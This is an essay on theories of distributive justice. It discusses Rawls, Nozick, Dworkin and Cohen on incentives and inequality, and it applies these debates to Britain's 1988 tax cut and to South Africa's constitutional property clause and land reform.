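In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls tells the better endowed that nobody could live well without cooperation, and that the less fortunate will cooperate willingly only on reasonable terms. He says the difference principle seems to offer such terms. Nozick restates the proposal bluntly by having the worse endowed say they will cooperate only if they get as much as possible. He then has the better endowed make the same demand for themselves. In the invented economies from earlier sections, the worse endowed would ask for B, which gives the bottom 12 and the top 40, and the better endowed would ask for C, which gives the bottom 11 and the top 90. Nozick asks why the first demand isn't outrageous if the second is.

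Nozick also doubts that the better endowed gain more from cooperation. To measure the gains, he imagines each group working only with its own members. Suppose the better endowed would then have 30 each and the others 6, and a free market joining the two groups would raise these figures to 36 and 16. The better endowed gain 6, while the others gain 10 because they now benefit from other people's inventions and skills. The difference principle would transfer still more to the group that had already gained the most.

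Nozick is right that the passage he attacks does not support the difference principle over any other terms. Everyone's dependence on cooperation is a reason for everyone to compromise, but it doesn't show which compromise they should make. Rawls's better argument starts from equal shares and requires that the fortunate not gain at the expense of the unfortunate. It assumes that equality is the natural starting point among citizens, which Nozick also rejects. He points out that a woman who goes to one cinema rather than the one next door does not have to justify treating their owners differently. He accepts that governments must justify treating people differently, but says that in a free society most incomes come from individual choices, not from the government.

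This point is weaker than it looks, because governments also decide which contracts are valid, who inherits, how long a patent lasts and which children go to good schools. The cinema owners' incomes depend on all of these decisions as well as on the woman's taste.

Nozick also examines the claim that nobody deserves his or her talents. He argues that Rawls cannot appeal to the rule that people should have only what they morally deserve, since Rawls himself rejects it. Rawls also cannot argue that any inequality with an arbitrary cause is arbitrary, because the difference principle allows some people to be paid more for using talents they have by luck. Nozick adds that people can be entitled to things they do not deserve. A painter need not have earned her eye for colour to own her painting, and the grounds of a claim need not themselves be "deserved, all the way down". Nozick also objects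 that Rawls leaves out how people *choose* to develop what they were born with.

Since Rawls agrees that people own their talents, the disagreement is about one step in Nozick's argument. Nozick says that anyone entitled to something is also entitled to whatever flows from it by legitimate processes. Rawls can accept this and answer that a just society decides which processes are legitimate, including how much of a fee goes in tax.

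### When fair exchanges add up to unfair conditions

Rawls agreed that it is attractive to let a society develop through free agreements that people make fairly and then keep. His main reply to Nozick was that an agreement is free and fair only if the surrounding conditions are fair, and that over several generations many separate agreements, each fair by itself, are likely to destroy those conditions. Wealth collects in a few hands, and equal opportunity and the fair value of the vote disappear.

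Suppose ten farming families own ten acres each. In bad years some sell an acre to a neighbour at a fair price, without fraud or threats. After forty years one family owns 70 acres and employs most of the village. A young man whose grandparents sold their land now has to take whatever wage this family offers. No sale was wrong, and his wage contract involves no force, but he bargains from a weaker position than his grandparents did.

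No rule for individual buyers could prevent this erosion of fair background conditions. Someone buying one acre cannot foresee the combined effect of thousands of other sales, and having to work it out before every purchase would be an impossible burden. Rawls therefore asks individuals to follow only simple rules against force and fraud, which leaves them free to pursue their own aims. Separate institutions, including inheritance taxes, schools and limits on the concentration of property, keep background conditions fair. They need continual adjustment because the erosion never stops.

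This also answers another of Nozick's objections. A family would not spend all its resources on its least talented child, and Nozick asks why a principle that seems wrong for a family should be right for a society. Rawls replies that the basic structure, unlike a family, shapes everybody's prospects from birth and produces totals that nobody intended.

Nozick anticipated part of this. In a footnote to the Chamberlain example, he says that people who believe in background institutions might accept his argument "if kept in its proper place". But he adds that if those institutions did not arise from voluntary actions, someone must justify the limits they impose. The family with 70 acres could make the point more sharply. It paid for every acre and may wonder why it should be the one to pay for repairing the background conditions.

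Nozick accepts a limit on purchases that are innocent one by one. Just as nobody may take the only water hole, nobody may buy up all the drinkable water from separate owners, and he says that every title to property carries a "historical shadow" of this condition. It would restrict the village's largest landowner if the others became worse off than they would be without private property. Rawls asks whether they are worse off than free and equal citizens need to be. Both men therefore let the cumulative result limit what an owner may do, but they disagree about the standard for judging it. Neither offers much evidence about how often markets produce such results. Rawls calls the erosion likely, and Nozick says he believes the opposite as a matter of history.

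### What Rawls might have written to libertarians

Rawls wrote only a few pages about Nozick. In *The Unwritten Theory of Justice*, Barbara Fried (2011) asks how Rawls would have changed his theory if he had written it against libertarians, who think the state should do little more than protect people and their property. She points out that the word "libertarianism" does not appear in the 1971 book, where Rawls argued mainly against utilitarianism. Yet after 1974 most general readers saw Rawls and Nozick as each other's chief rivals.

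Fried begins by noting that Rawls and libertarians both think of people as free and equal, with a right to pursue their own aims. The libertarian Loren Lomasky could adopt Rawls's first principle almost word for word. The two sides disagree about which liberties are basic. Rawls left out the freedom to accumulate capital, and Fried thinks he did so because of his own view about which aims matter most. A person who mainly wants to become rich could complain that Rawls protects other people's projects better than his.

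She suggests that Rawls could have gone two ways. He could have taken people's actual aims as given, protected property much more strongly and replaced the difference principle with a decent minimum for all. Most libertarians would then have accepted his theory, if grudgingly, as a form of individualism. Alternatively, he could have kept strong civil and political liberties and broad redistribution, and admitted that the redistribution rests on what people owe to others, not on their own advantage. She expects this version, too, to replace the difference principle with a better compromise between equality and total welfare.

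Fried supports the second suggestion with a puzzle from Nozick. Rawls imagines telling a well-off man why he should not complain about having less than he might. But behind the veil of ignorance the man doesn't know that he is well off, and once it is lifted he can only complain about a principle he would have chosen himself. Fried concludes that Rawls is addressing people who know their positions, and that his argument must appeal to a duty to share.

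I think Fried leaves out Rawls's answer in the *Restatement*, where the difference principle expresses reciprocity. He could tell Chamberlain that the law enforces his contract and protects his $250,000, and that the people with least must obey this law too, so they should have a good reason to support it. This appeals to more than Chamberlain's advantage without asking him to be generous. It works only if he accepts the other citizens as equals in setting the rules, so it will not persuade a libertarian who thinks the rules of property are already settled. Fried also says that Rawls backed away from the difference principle in his later writings. He allowed that a liberal society might do without it, but he kept it in the *Restatement* as part of his own view.

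Fried argues that libertarians face problems too. Nozick wants to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights, yet he lets the largest protection agency in a territory suppress its competitors without their consent. Fried thinks his real reason is the benefit of having a single authority. If that benefit justifies overriding consent, it is hard to say why the benefits of other public goods don't justify making people pay for them too.

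Both theories also depend on facts. If unregulated markets did the most for the poorest, the difference principle would require them. Most libertarians accept a basic minimum, and left-libertarians hold that natural resources belong to everyone and would share their value through taxes. Some versions of left-libertarianism would redistribute at least as much as Rawls.

### The shipwreck auction

Fried notes that libertarians object to Rawls for ignoring how people came to be poor, and that many egalitarians have come to agree. The difference principle concerns the position of the worst-off group, regardless of who worked. Ronald Dworkin, who had used the poker hand against Rawls, tried to correct this in a two-part 1981 article, "What Is Equality?". *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a review of a book about his theory, explains that a fair distribution, in his terms, should be "ambition-sensitive"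 but not "endowment-sensitive". People who save or choose profitable work may end up with more, but nobody should have more merely because of inborn talent.

Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources, who accept that none of them has a prior claim to these. The resources are much like manna from heaven, so Nozick's complaint that goods come already attached to people with claims on them does not yet apply. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells to use as money, and they auction everything on the island.

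Suppose there are only two people, Grace and Hugo, with 100 shells each. Bidding settles at 80 for a field, 60 for a fishing cove and 5 for each of twelve goats. Grace buys the field and four goats, and Hugo buys the cove and eight goats. Neither would swap, since each could have bought the other's lot for the same 100 shells, so the division passes what Dworkin calls the envy test. *Dworkin on equality of resources*, a set of Pomona College class notes, defines resources as equal if and only if nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. The test concerns preferences, not feelings of envy. Giving each person half of everything would also pass, but Grace does not like fishing and Hugo does not like digging, so both are happier after the auction.

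They then begin to work and trade. Dworkin applies the test to work and income together. If Grace has a better harvest because she works longer, Hugo has no complaint, since he could have chosen her long days along with her harvest. But if she has a gift for farming and he has none, he cannot get her harvest by working as she does, and the test fails. Dworkin therefore rejects the view that an equal start followed by free trade is enough. The reason for equalising the land is that nobody did anything to deserve more of it, and that is true of talent as well.

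One remedy would be to auction people's labour along with the goats. Dworkin thought this would enslave the talented. His character Adrian could earn a fortune by farming, so others would bid heavily for the right to his work. He would have to spend most of his shells to keep control of his own time, even if he preferred to write mediocre poetry that earned him little. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) argues that this objection fails, and that without the labour auction the talented keep an advantage that no egalitarian can justify. Dworkin agrees with Nozick to some extent, since he will not treat a person's working time as part of the common stock.

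### Insurance against having little talent

Dworkin's own solution is insurance. He separates option luck, which people take on by choice, as when they buy shares, from brute luck, which happens to them. Someone who could have insured against an accident but chose not to has taken a gamble. Insurance thus converts brute luck into option luck, according to Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017). But nobody can insure against something that has already happened, and for a person born blind, a policy against blindness would cost more than the care. Dworkin therefore asks what insurance people *would* have bought if they had all faced the same risk, and would use taxes to collect the premiums and make the payments.

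He treats lack of talent the same way, and argues that people would not insure for very high incomes. Suppose each buyer has an equal chance of being able to earn 100 or 20 from full-time work, and half as much from half-time work. The policies below pay anyone with low talent the difference between 20 and the insured level, however long they work, and everybody pays the premium that covers the average payment.

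| Insured level | Premium | Low talent, full time | Low talent, half time | High talent, full time | High talent, half time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 90 | 40 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Full insurance gives everyone 60 from full-time work. But a talented person who wants to work half time is left with 10, and so has to keep doing whatever work pays best to meet the premium. Modest insurance avoids this problem and still helps the less talented. Dworkin expects most people to choose something like it, so his theory supports real redistribution without making the lowest income as high as possible.

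The notes from Pomona College raise the worry that the average policy might be too small to meet a disabled person's needs, which would conflict with the aim of treating every life as equally important. Dworkin's own objection to Rawls also applies to his imaginary insurance, since a high earner could tell him that she never agreed to the premium. His best answer is that the insurance only estimates how large a transfer would make up for unequal luck, and that the duty to pay comes from the right to equal concern, not from the insurance. Nozick would deny that this right gives anyone a share in what she earns.

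Dworkin also has to separate ambition from talent, and he accepted that nobody can do this exactly, since people develop their talents by choice and choose their aims partly by what they are good at. Chamberlain was more than seven feet tall and practised for years, and no tax office could work out how much of the $250,000 came from his height. In practice, then, Dworkin's premium has to rise with income, and a player who had earned the same amount mostly by hard work would pay the same tax.

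## The British tax cut of 1988: whether the talented may ask for more

Nozick defended Wilt Chamberlain's $250,000 by arguing that it belonged to him. People who want lower taxes on high incomes often argue instead that talented people work harder when they keep more of their pay, and that the poor benefit from the extra work. Defenders of the British government used this argument after March 1988, when Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's finance minister, cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) criticized this defense of the cut and accused Rawls of a similar mistake.

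Cohen set out the argument in three steps:

1. Economic inequality is justified when it makes the worst-off people materially better off.
2. When the top rate is 40 percent, talented rich people produce more than they do at 60 percent, and this makes the worst off materially better off.
3. The government should therefore not raise the top rate back to 60 percent.

The moral premise is close to the difference principle, so followers of Rawls who disliked the cut had to attack the factual premise. They denied that Britain's large inequalities helped the poor.

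A surgeon who earns £100,000 and, to keep the sums simple, pays the top rate on all of it would owe £40,000 at 40 percent and £60,000 at 60 percent if he worked as before. The higher rate would bring in less money only if his earnings fell below about £66,700, a drop of a third. Even without extra revenue, the lower rate could help the poor, for example if managers worked harder and created jobs. Cohen had doubts about whether the tax cut helped the poor, but accepted that it did for the sake of argument. He discussed only high pay for skill, not returns on capital, and did not object to extra pay for unpleasant jobs.

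### What the talented could tell the poor

Some reasons persuade one listener and not another. A man whose car is being repaired may tell a friend who drives that long bus rides give him a right to be grumpy, but the same complaint sounds weak to a fellow passenger who has no car and takes the bus every day. Under Cohen's interpersonal test, an argument for a policy passes only if any member of a society could use it to justify the policy to any other member.

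His example of an argument that fails is a kidnapper's. Children should be with their parents, the kidnapper will return the child only if the parents pay, and so the parents should pay. A friend of the family could reasonably make this argument. When the kidnapper makes it, the premises are just as true, but the parents can ask him why he won't return the child without the money. He cannot treat his own refusal as a fact that everyone, himself included, has to accept.

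Cohen then imagined well-paid managers and professionals making the argument for Lawson's cut to people who depend on the state. They explain that if the tax goes up, they will work less, and there will be less money to heat their listeners' homes. The listeners can ask why, since the high earners would still be much better off than they are. The high earners cannot reply that the inequality is necessary to help the poor, because their own decision to work less makes it necessary.

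Cohen compared high earners to kidnappers because both help to make a premise true and then cite it as a reason for giving them money. He did not think high earners were as bad, and he accepted that withholding work is very different from withholding a child. The comparison might seem to fail because a kidnapper acting alone can make the premise true, whereas no single surgeon can. Cohen answered that a member of a large gang of kidnappers could not excuse himself by saying that the others would have held the child without him.

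An argument that fails the test can still give the poor a good reason to vote for low taxes. Cohen objected that such an argument treats rich and poor as if they did not belong to the same community. He noticed that British academics who wanted higher salaries warned that "academics will go abroad" and avoided saying "we'll go abroad", which would have invited the question of whether they ought to go. High earners could also claim to deserve their money or, as Nozick thought, to be entitled to it. Cohen disagreed with these claims but did not argue that they fail the test. Rawls could not use them, because he had rejected desert and entitlement as basic grounds for unequal pay.

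### High earners with a good answer

Cohen compared three combinations of work and tax. The table applies them to the invented surgeon, on the assumption that at a 60 percent tax rate he would choose to work less and earn £60,000.

| What the surgeon does | He keeps | He pays in tax |
|---|---|---|
| Works as before at 60 percent | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| Works as before at 40 percent | £60,000 | £40,000 |
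| Works less at 60 percent | £24,000 | £36,000 |

The poor do best if the surgeon works as before at the higher tax rate, but he would like that least. Whether he can justify his choice depends on what the work is like for him. If long hours for £40,000 would make him miserable, and worse off overall than people on ordinary pay, the extra £20,000 only compensates him for the burden, and Cohen did not object to it. If he likes surgery so much that he would work just as hard at 60 percent, he is bluffing and the factual premise is false. In what Cohen called the standard case, the surgeon really would work less, although he could work as before and still have a higher income and a better job than most people. Cohen thought most high earners were in this position.

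High earners might say that they cannot work as hard for less money. Cohen thought this mostly untrue, since even when taxed at 60 percent they could afford whatever rest and comfort their work required. In the seminar after the lectures, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that people cannot summon some motives at will, and gave the example of a runner who needs competitors to reach his best times. Cohen conceded that he had not shown that egalitarian motives could sustain a large society, but he added that the runner's desire to win has nothing to do with money.

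The talented might also say that the poor would ask for more if they were in their place. Cohen replied that a slave need not be impressed when his master tells him that he too would have kept slaves if he had been born a master.

### Strict and lax readings of the difference principle

Whether Rawls's principle permits the surgeon's extra income depends on what makes an inequality necessary. On the strict reading, it is necessary only if the worst off would do worse without it whatever people chose to do. On the lax reading, it may also be necessary because talented people will not do their most useful work for less pay.

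Cohen's example of two brothers, here called Alan and Bill, shows how the lax and strict readings differ. In New York, Alan has a standard of living of 6 and Bill has 5. In Chicago they would have 10 and 6, and in Boston 8 and 7. Suppose Alan is willing to move to Chicago but refuses to move to Boston. On the lax reading they should go to Chicago, because Bill gets 6 there and only 5 if they stay. On the strict reading they should go to Boston, because only Alan's refusal prevents it.

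Cohen argued that Rawls needed the strict reading. Rawls compared the difference principle to the attitude of a family whose members do not wish to gain unless doing so helps the others, and Alan does not have that attitude. Rawls also wrote that citizens of a just society act on its principles in their daily lives and avoid exploiting the accidents of nature and social position. A person who demands as much as the market will pay for a rare talent seems to exploit an accident of nature. Yet Rawls plainly accepted high pay as an incentive.

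Rawls seems to answer this in *A Theory of Justice*, where he wrote that the people in the original position cannot complain of one another's motives, since they are assumed to take no interest in one another. Cohen replied that Rawls made this assumption only to work out which principles people would choose, so it does not follow that citizens who live by those principles should be just as indifferent.

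Cohen did not think governments should set taxes as if everyone already accepted the strict reading. If the talented would work less without incentives, he thought it reckless to refuse to offer them, much as parents are often right to pay a ransom. He called the lax principle one of "damage limitation" and said that incentives might sometimes be "the best injustice we can get". He could therefore have supported Lawson's tax rate if the factual premise were true, and still denied that the resulting incomes were just.

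### The gardener who could be a doctor

In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), Cohen discusses a woman who could be either a gardener or a doctor. The philosopher John Holbo gives the figures in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe* (2009). She would rather garden if both jobs paid £20,000, but she would become a doctor for £50,000. Other people need her much more as a doctor. Suppose that her gardening is worth £25,000 a year to others and her medicine £80,000.

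| Her choice | Her pay | Gain to others after paying her | Her ranking | Others' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor at £50,000 | £50,000 | £30,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Gardener at £20,000 | £20,000 | £5,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Doctor at £20,000 | £20,000 | £60,000 | 3 | 1 |

If a gardener would become a doctor for £50,000 but not for £20,000, and everybody else earns £20,000, a society seems unable to have equal pay, an efficient result and free choice of work all at once. Paying her £50,000 breaks equality. Leaving her in the garden is inefficient, because she and everyone else would be better off if she became a doctor for £50,000. Making her practise medicine for £20,000 takes away her freedom. Rawls would keep freedom and efficiency and accept the inequality.

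Cohen thought that a society could have all three if she chose to be a doctor for £20,000 because she believed in equality. He assumed that medicine would still give her a good life, though not the one she liked best. He also doubted that she could defend her refusal on grounds of fulfilment, since she would give up the garden for another £30,000. This is a little unfair to her, because people often give up something they love for enough money to do other things they love, such as buying a house or working fewer years.

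Holbo objected that the gardener could not know whether she was needed as a doctor. If enough other people are becoming doctors, she can go on gardening. If too few are, one more volunteer will not end the shortage, and the government should raise doctors' pay, after which she would become a doctor in the ordinary way. In a war the need is clear, because everyone can see the wounded. On this view, people learn from wages where others need their skills, and Cohen's society would lose that information.

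One more doctor still treats patients, even if there remain too few, so the woman has a weak excuse if she says that she can't end the shortage alone. She has a better one if she doesn't know that doctors are needed. Readers of Holbo's post suggested that governments could publish forecasts of shortages, or adopt a scheme by the political theorist Joseph Carens, whose work Cohen admired. Under this scheme the market would set wages as it does now, taxes would then make incomes equal, and people would still seek the best-paid work they could do, out of a sense of duty. The woman would see that doctors earn £50,000 before tax and conclude that people needed her. Holbo found it far-fetched that people would respond in the usual way to money they could not keep.

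### Institutions and personal choices

Defenders of Rawls often reply that his principles apply to the basic structure and not to personal choices. If laws and taxes are just, a surgeon who obeys them and accepts the salary a hospital offers does nothing unjust, whatever his motives. This fits Rawls's answer to Nozick, that correcting the combined effect of many fair exchanges is a job for institutions.

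*Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls* (Estlund, 1998) describes Cohen's answer as a dilemma. The market and the family profoundly affect how people fare. If they belong to the basic structure, it is hard to see why the principles should not govern how people behave in them. If they do not, Rawls needs to explain why, since he applies his principles to the basic structure because of its profound effects. Of two countries with the same perfectly fair tax laws, one might have surgeons who demand ten times the average wage, and the other surgeons content with twice the average. The poor would do better in the second.

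In 2025, *Reciprocity, self interest and citizen virtue in justice as fairness* restated the defence, arguing that Rawls meant the difference principle to compare social positions over time, not the incomes of particular people at one moment. It also argued that citizens need not give up self-interest in the market, because no citizen's own choices can affect the justice of the background institutions. This is a reasonable account of what Rawls asked of individuals, and it clears the surgeon of blame for the whole distribution. It is less successful against Cohen's central claim, which is about what a whole society of just people would be like, because the surgeons' shared attitude to pay affects the position of the worst off even though no single surgeon's attitude does.

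Lister (2019), in *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives*, partially defends Rawls by arguing that some duties of justice bind people only if others reciprocate. He argues that talented people who accept market wages do not commit a kind of exploitation that is wrong whatever others do. This seems right for a surgeon in present-day Britain. If he alone took £20,000, he would make a sacrifice that his colleagues refused to share. But in the society Cohen imagined, the others would also accept modest pay, and the surgeon would lose this excuse.

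### Freedom to choose an occupation

Free choice of occupation is among Rawls's primary goods, and he ranked liberty above the difference principle. His defenders can therefore say that a just society may not force the gardener to become a doctor, and must instead offer her enough pay that she is willing. Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, argues that citizens can appeal to this freedom to justify incentive inequalities to one another, so these inequalities would pass Cohen's test.

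The reply is decisive against conscription, but Cohen did not propose it. He thought the woman ought to become a doctor but that nobody should force her to. As Holbo explains Cohen's point, people who believe they should help an old lady across the road do not lose any freedom when one appears. A duty can still weigh heavily on a person's life. Fabre (2010) argues in *Distributive Justice and Freedom* that Cohen's view commits him to holding that the talented have a moral duty to choose socially useful work, and that his arguments against forcing them fail. If the gardener's refusal is unjust to the sick, Cohen needs to explain why the state may tax her but may not tell her what work to do.

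His explanation was that the state would have to pry into how much each person likes different kinds of work. *Freedom of occupational choice* finds this inadequate, because conscripting people into jobs would be repugnant even if the state already had the information. A right to self-ownership would be a natural and better explanation of the wrong, but an awkward one for egalitarians, since Nozick used the same idea to argue against income tax. *Can liberal egalitarians protect the occupational freedom of the economically talented?* concludes that Rawls's theory lacks the resources to make free choice of occupation a basic liberty. Like freedom of contract, it would then need some other justification for its protection.

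### How much self-interest is reasonable

Cohen accepted that everyone may pursue their own interests to some reasonable extent, even when this makes things worse for the badly off. But he thought this modest right could not justify the gap between luxury and poverty in Britain.

Estlund argues that if Cohen allows this much, he must also allow people to act out of affection for family and friends, to honour moral duties that outweigh helping the poor, and to pursue other morally worthwhile aims. In his example, Paul runs a small restaurant for $30,000 and would love to be a doctor in a poor area. His brother Peter keeps house for both of them and would rather be a musician. Paul would practise medicine for about $30,000 if he had only himself to think of. He asks for $100,000 because nothing less would let Peter follow his ambition too, and he thinks it unfair to pursue his own dream while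 Peter does the housework. The poor will get their doctor only if Paul becomes much richer than they are, although he is not greedy. Insisting that he do it for $30,000 would put fraternity with strangers ahead of fraternity with his brother.

This is the most damaging reply to Cohen's claim that a society of just people would need no unequal incentives, though it has limits that Estlund accepts. Paul's reasons do not support a surgeon who asks for as much as he can get without considering the poor. Estlund agrees that the spirit behind the difference principle condemns such selfishness, but he sees no way to tell how much inequality the acceptable motives would produce, and it might be nearly as much as selfishness would.

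Cohen had a further argument that the example does not refute. Suppose a reasonable balance between the gardener's interests and those of others would leave her with £35,000 as a doctor. A government following the lax principle would leave her with £50,000 if she would not do the job for less, and with £25,000 if she were willing to do it for that. Her income under the lax principle depends on what she will accept, so it matches a reasonable balance only by coincidence. If people have a right to pursue their own interests, that right supports some incentives but does not justify the lax principle itself.

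Estlund thinks Rawls's guarantee of the fair value of the political liberties may limit inequality more strictly, since large fortunes could threaten that value even if they benefited the poor.

### Rules that people can check

In *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998), the philosopher Andrew Williams argued that Rawls's principles govern public rules. People must be able to know what these rules require of them and whether others are following them. A tax rate meets this condition, but a shared understanding that the talented will ask for no more than they reasonably need does not, because nobody can see how much the gardener dislikes medicine, how tiring she finds it or how many relatives she supports. Citizens who cannot check one another may come to suspect that others are cheating.

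Cohen answered with the British experience of the Second World War, when people expected one another to do their bit. Nobody could say exactly how much each person owed, yet the expectation changed how people behaved. Rawls's theory also relies on conduct that is hard to check. Fair equality of opportunity requires employers to judge applicants on merit. An employer's prejudice can be as hard to detect as a surgeon's reasons for wanting more money, but few people would say that prejudice is consistent with justice whenever nobody can prove it.

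Williams's argument still gives a good reason to base a tax system on what officials can observe, and to be slow to accuse particular people of greed. It gives weaker support to the claim that a society is fully just when its doctors privately know they could easily manage on less. Voluntary restraint may also be harder to sustain for a whole working life than for six years of war with an enemy across the Channel.

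### Bargaining over pay after the veil lifts

People in Rawls's society apply for jobs after the veil of ignorance is lifted, when they know their talents. The parties in the original position can fix the rule that inequalities must help the worst off, but not the pay a future doctor will demand. If she refuses to work for less than £50,000, the lax principle permits a gap of £30,000 between her and people on £20,000; if she would accept £25,000, it permits a gap of £5,000. The same rule, chosen under the same fair conditions, therefore leads to different distributions, depending on how people bargain once they know their talents.

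Taxes can remove part of this advantage. If a hospital paid her £70,000, the state could take £20,000 and she would still become a doctor, just as it could tax the rent of Gauthier's hockey player and he would still play. But the state cannot leave her with less than £50,000 without losing her as a doctor, unless it forces her or she changes her mind. So she keeps part of her threat advantage even under rules designed to remove it.

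Someone who thinks people can agree on fair rules only from known positions may see nothing wrong with this. The doctor takes nothing from her patients, who would be no better off if she had never existed, so she does not break Gauthier's rule against gaining at other people's expense, whereas the kidnapper clearly does. A person who believes that her talents are hers to sell on the best terms will find this difference decisive.

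A doctor who accepts Rawls's view that she was merely lucky in her talents could still justify some extra pay by pointing to her brother's ambitions, the strain of the work, or a limited right to live as she likes. But she cannot justify it by saying that the poor need her to have the money, because they need her to have it only as long as she insists on it.

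## South Africa's constitution: rules agreed after an unjust distribution

The people who negotiated South Africa's constitution in the early 1990s had no veil of ignorance. They knew who owned the farms, who commanded the army and who would win an election. They also knew that earlier governments had created much of this distribution by law.

### How the law divided the land

The Natives Land Act, which came into force on 19 June 1913, barred black Africans, about two-thirds of the population, from buying or renting land outside areas that made up roughly 7 percent of the country. A second law in 1936 promised to raise the share to about 13 percent, though governments took decades to buy the extra land. Sol Plaatje, a journalist who travelled among evicted families, wrote in *Native Life in South Africa* (1916) that the black South African had become "a pariah in the land of his birth".

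These laws predate apartheid, the system of racial separation that the National Party built after winning the 1948 election. Qumba (2025), in *Does the New Expropriation Act 13 of 2024 address Historical Inequalities*, treats 1913 as the year dispossession became official, but colonists had already taken most of the land by conquest. Removals continued under apartheid, and the Surplus People Project, a research group, estimated that the state forced about 3.5 million people from their homes between 1960 and 1983.

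According to a 2017 Constitutional Court judgment, cited in court papers by the Association for Rural Advancement (2026), a land-rights group, South African governments had two purposes in dispossessing black people. They wanted more land for white farmers, and they wanted to stop black people from supporting themselves by farming, to force them to work for low wages on white farms and in the mines.

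Land also affected voting rights in the Cape, where a black man could vote if he met a property qualification. In 1917 the country's highest court held that the 1913 Act did not apply there, because it would have kept black men from qualifying. In 1936 Parliament took black voters off the common roll and extended the land restrictions to the Cape.

Hardly any theory of justice would justify this starting point. Rawls calls the distribution of natural endowments neither just nor unjust, but this distribution of land came from laws that a parliament chose, so it can be unjust. Gauthier would undo holdings that people got by making others worse off, and Nozick's rectification principle would require much the same. Only Buchanan, whose method begins every reform from the status quo, would have people negotiate from the existing holdings.

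### Bargaining with known positions

In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released its leader, Nelson Mandela. Formal talks began in December 1991 but broke down in mid-1992 over how large a majority an elected assembly would need to adopt a constitution, and over a massacre in the township of Boipatong. The parties later resumed negotiations, and in November 1993 they agreed on an interim constitution.

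The government and the ANC could badly hurt each other, but neither could win outright. The government had the army and the police, but it faced strikes, protests and foreign sanctions. Most of the population supported the ANC, but it had no prospect of defeating the army. Joe Slovo, a communist leader and ANC negotiator, told his own side in 1992 that "we are not dealing with a defeated enemy". He proposed sharing power for a fixed number of years and honouring the contracts of existing civil servants. The interim constitution included a version of both proposals, allowing any party with at least 5 percent of the seats to join the cabinet until 1999 and letting officials keep their jobs and pensions.

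This is close to the pact that Buchanan calls disarmament, in which two people fight less because both gain by it. About 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and the first election in April 1994, so the negotiators had some idea of what they would face without an agreement. The case therefore refutes the view that people can agree on a constitution only if they do not know their positions in society.

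The final 1996 constitution also guarantees every adult citizen a vote, equality before the law, and freedom of religion, expression and association. It lets the state take measures to advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination, and it promises access to housing, health care, food, water and social security within the state's means. Rawls's liberty principle and the social minimum he wanted in a constitution would require much the same.

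The National Party, which represented a powerful minority, had a selfish reason to accept these rights. It knew that it would soon be in opposition, where it would need the free speech and independent courts that its own governments had restricted. But a farmer in 1993 could expect to remain a farmer under the new government if the constitution protected his title, so he had good reason to insist on that protection. People found it easier to agree on fair rules for politics than for property because only their political positions were about to be reversed.

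The elected assembly that wrote the final text was bound by 34 principles that the negotiators had agreed in 1993, and the Constitutional Court had to certify that the text complied with them. The property clause was among the last points the parties settled in 1996. Some objectors told the court that the clause protected owners too weakly because it contained no express right to acquire and hold property. The court let the clause stand, replying that democracies word this right in many different ways.

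### A clause that protects owners and orders reform

The preamble to the South African Government's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024) reproduces section 25, the property clause. The clause's first three subsections protect owners. No law may permit the state to deprive people of property arbitrarily. The state may expropriate property (take it without the owner's consent) only for a public purpose or in the public interest, and only with compensation that the parties agree on or a court approves.

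Compensation for expropriated property must be "just and equitable", which need not mean the market price. The apartheid-era law of 1975 had given priority to market value. A court must now consider all relevant circumstances, including the property's current use, the history of how the owner acquired and used it, its market value, the state's investment in it, and the purpose of the expropriation. Suppose a farm would sell for 10 million rand, and the owner's father bought it cheaply from the state after officials had removed the people living there. If state subsidies account for 4 million rand of the farm's value, a court might award much less than 10 million.

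Under the remaining subsections, the public interest includes the nation's commitment to land reform, and the state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to help citizens gain access to land on an equitable basis. People whose hold on their land is insecure because of past racial laws are entitled to secure tenure or comparable redress. People or communities who lost property after 19 June 1913 because of such laws are entitled to its return or to equitable redress. Chief Justice Mogoeng wrote in a 2013 judgment that the section is central to an "inevitable tension" between the wealthy and the previously disadvantaged.

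Because of the cutoff date, a family whose farm the state seized in 1960 can claim it back, while a family whose ancestors lost theirs to a colonial army in 1880 cannot. In 1997 the government defended the date by arguing that older claims overlap, have few written records and could set communities against one another. These difficulties are real, but the date also left the results of conquest in place.

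### How much land has changed hands

In 1994 the ANC promised to redistribute 30 percent of farmland, roughly 25 million hectares, within five years. The state mostly bought land from owners willing to sell, and by 1999 it had transferred only about 1 percent. It moved the deadline to 2014 and then moved it again.

Estimates of the total since then differ by more than a factor of two. Official figures from around 2018 gave about 8.4 million hectares, a tenth of commercial farmland. The agricultural economists Wandile Sihlobo and Johann Kirsten arrive at about 19 million hectares, roughly a quarter of the farmland that white people owned in 1994. They also count farms that black buyers paid for themselves, land that the state bought and kept, and claims that the state settled in cash. Private purchases should be included when measuring whether ownership has become less white, but not when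 judging whether the state has kept its promise. Farms that the state still owns and only leases to black farmers should probably not count towards that promise either.

The best-known figure on present ownership is also misleading. In *Land matter to be handled appropriately* (2018), the government's news agency, SAnews, reported the land reform department's statement that black South Africans own only 4 percent of the country's land. The figure comes from an audit of private ownership and covers only farmland owned by named individuals, of which white people owned 72 percent. It leaves out land owned by companies and trusts, to which the audit could not assign a race, and the communal land where millions of black people live. Ownership is very unequal, but nobody has an exact figure for all land.

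People also disagree about why reform has been slow. Many politicians blame the price of land. The Association for Rural Advancement, which supports paying owners less, tells the court that price contributes but is not the main cause. It puts more weight on small budgets, weak state departments, a lack of political will and confused policies. If it is right, the terms of the 1996 bargain explain only part of the outcome, since later governments could have done much more under the same clause.

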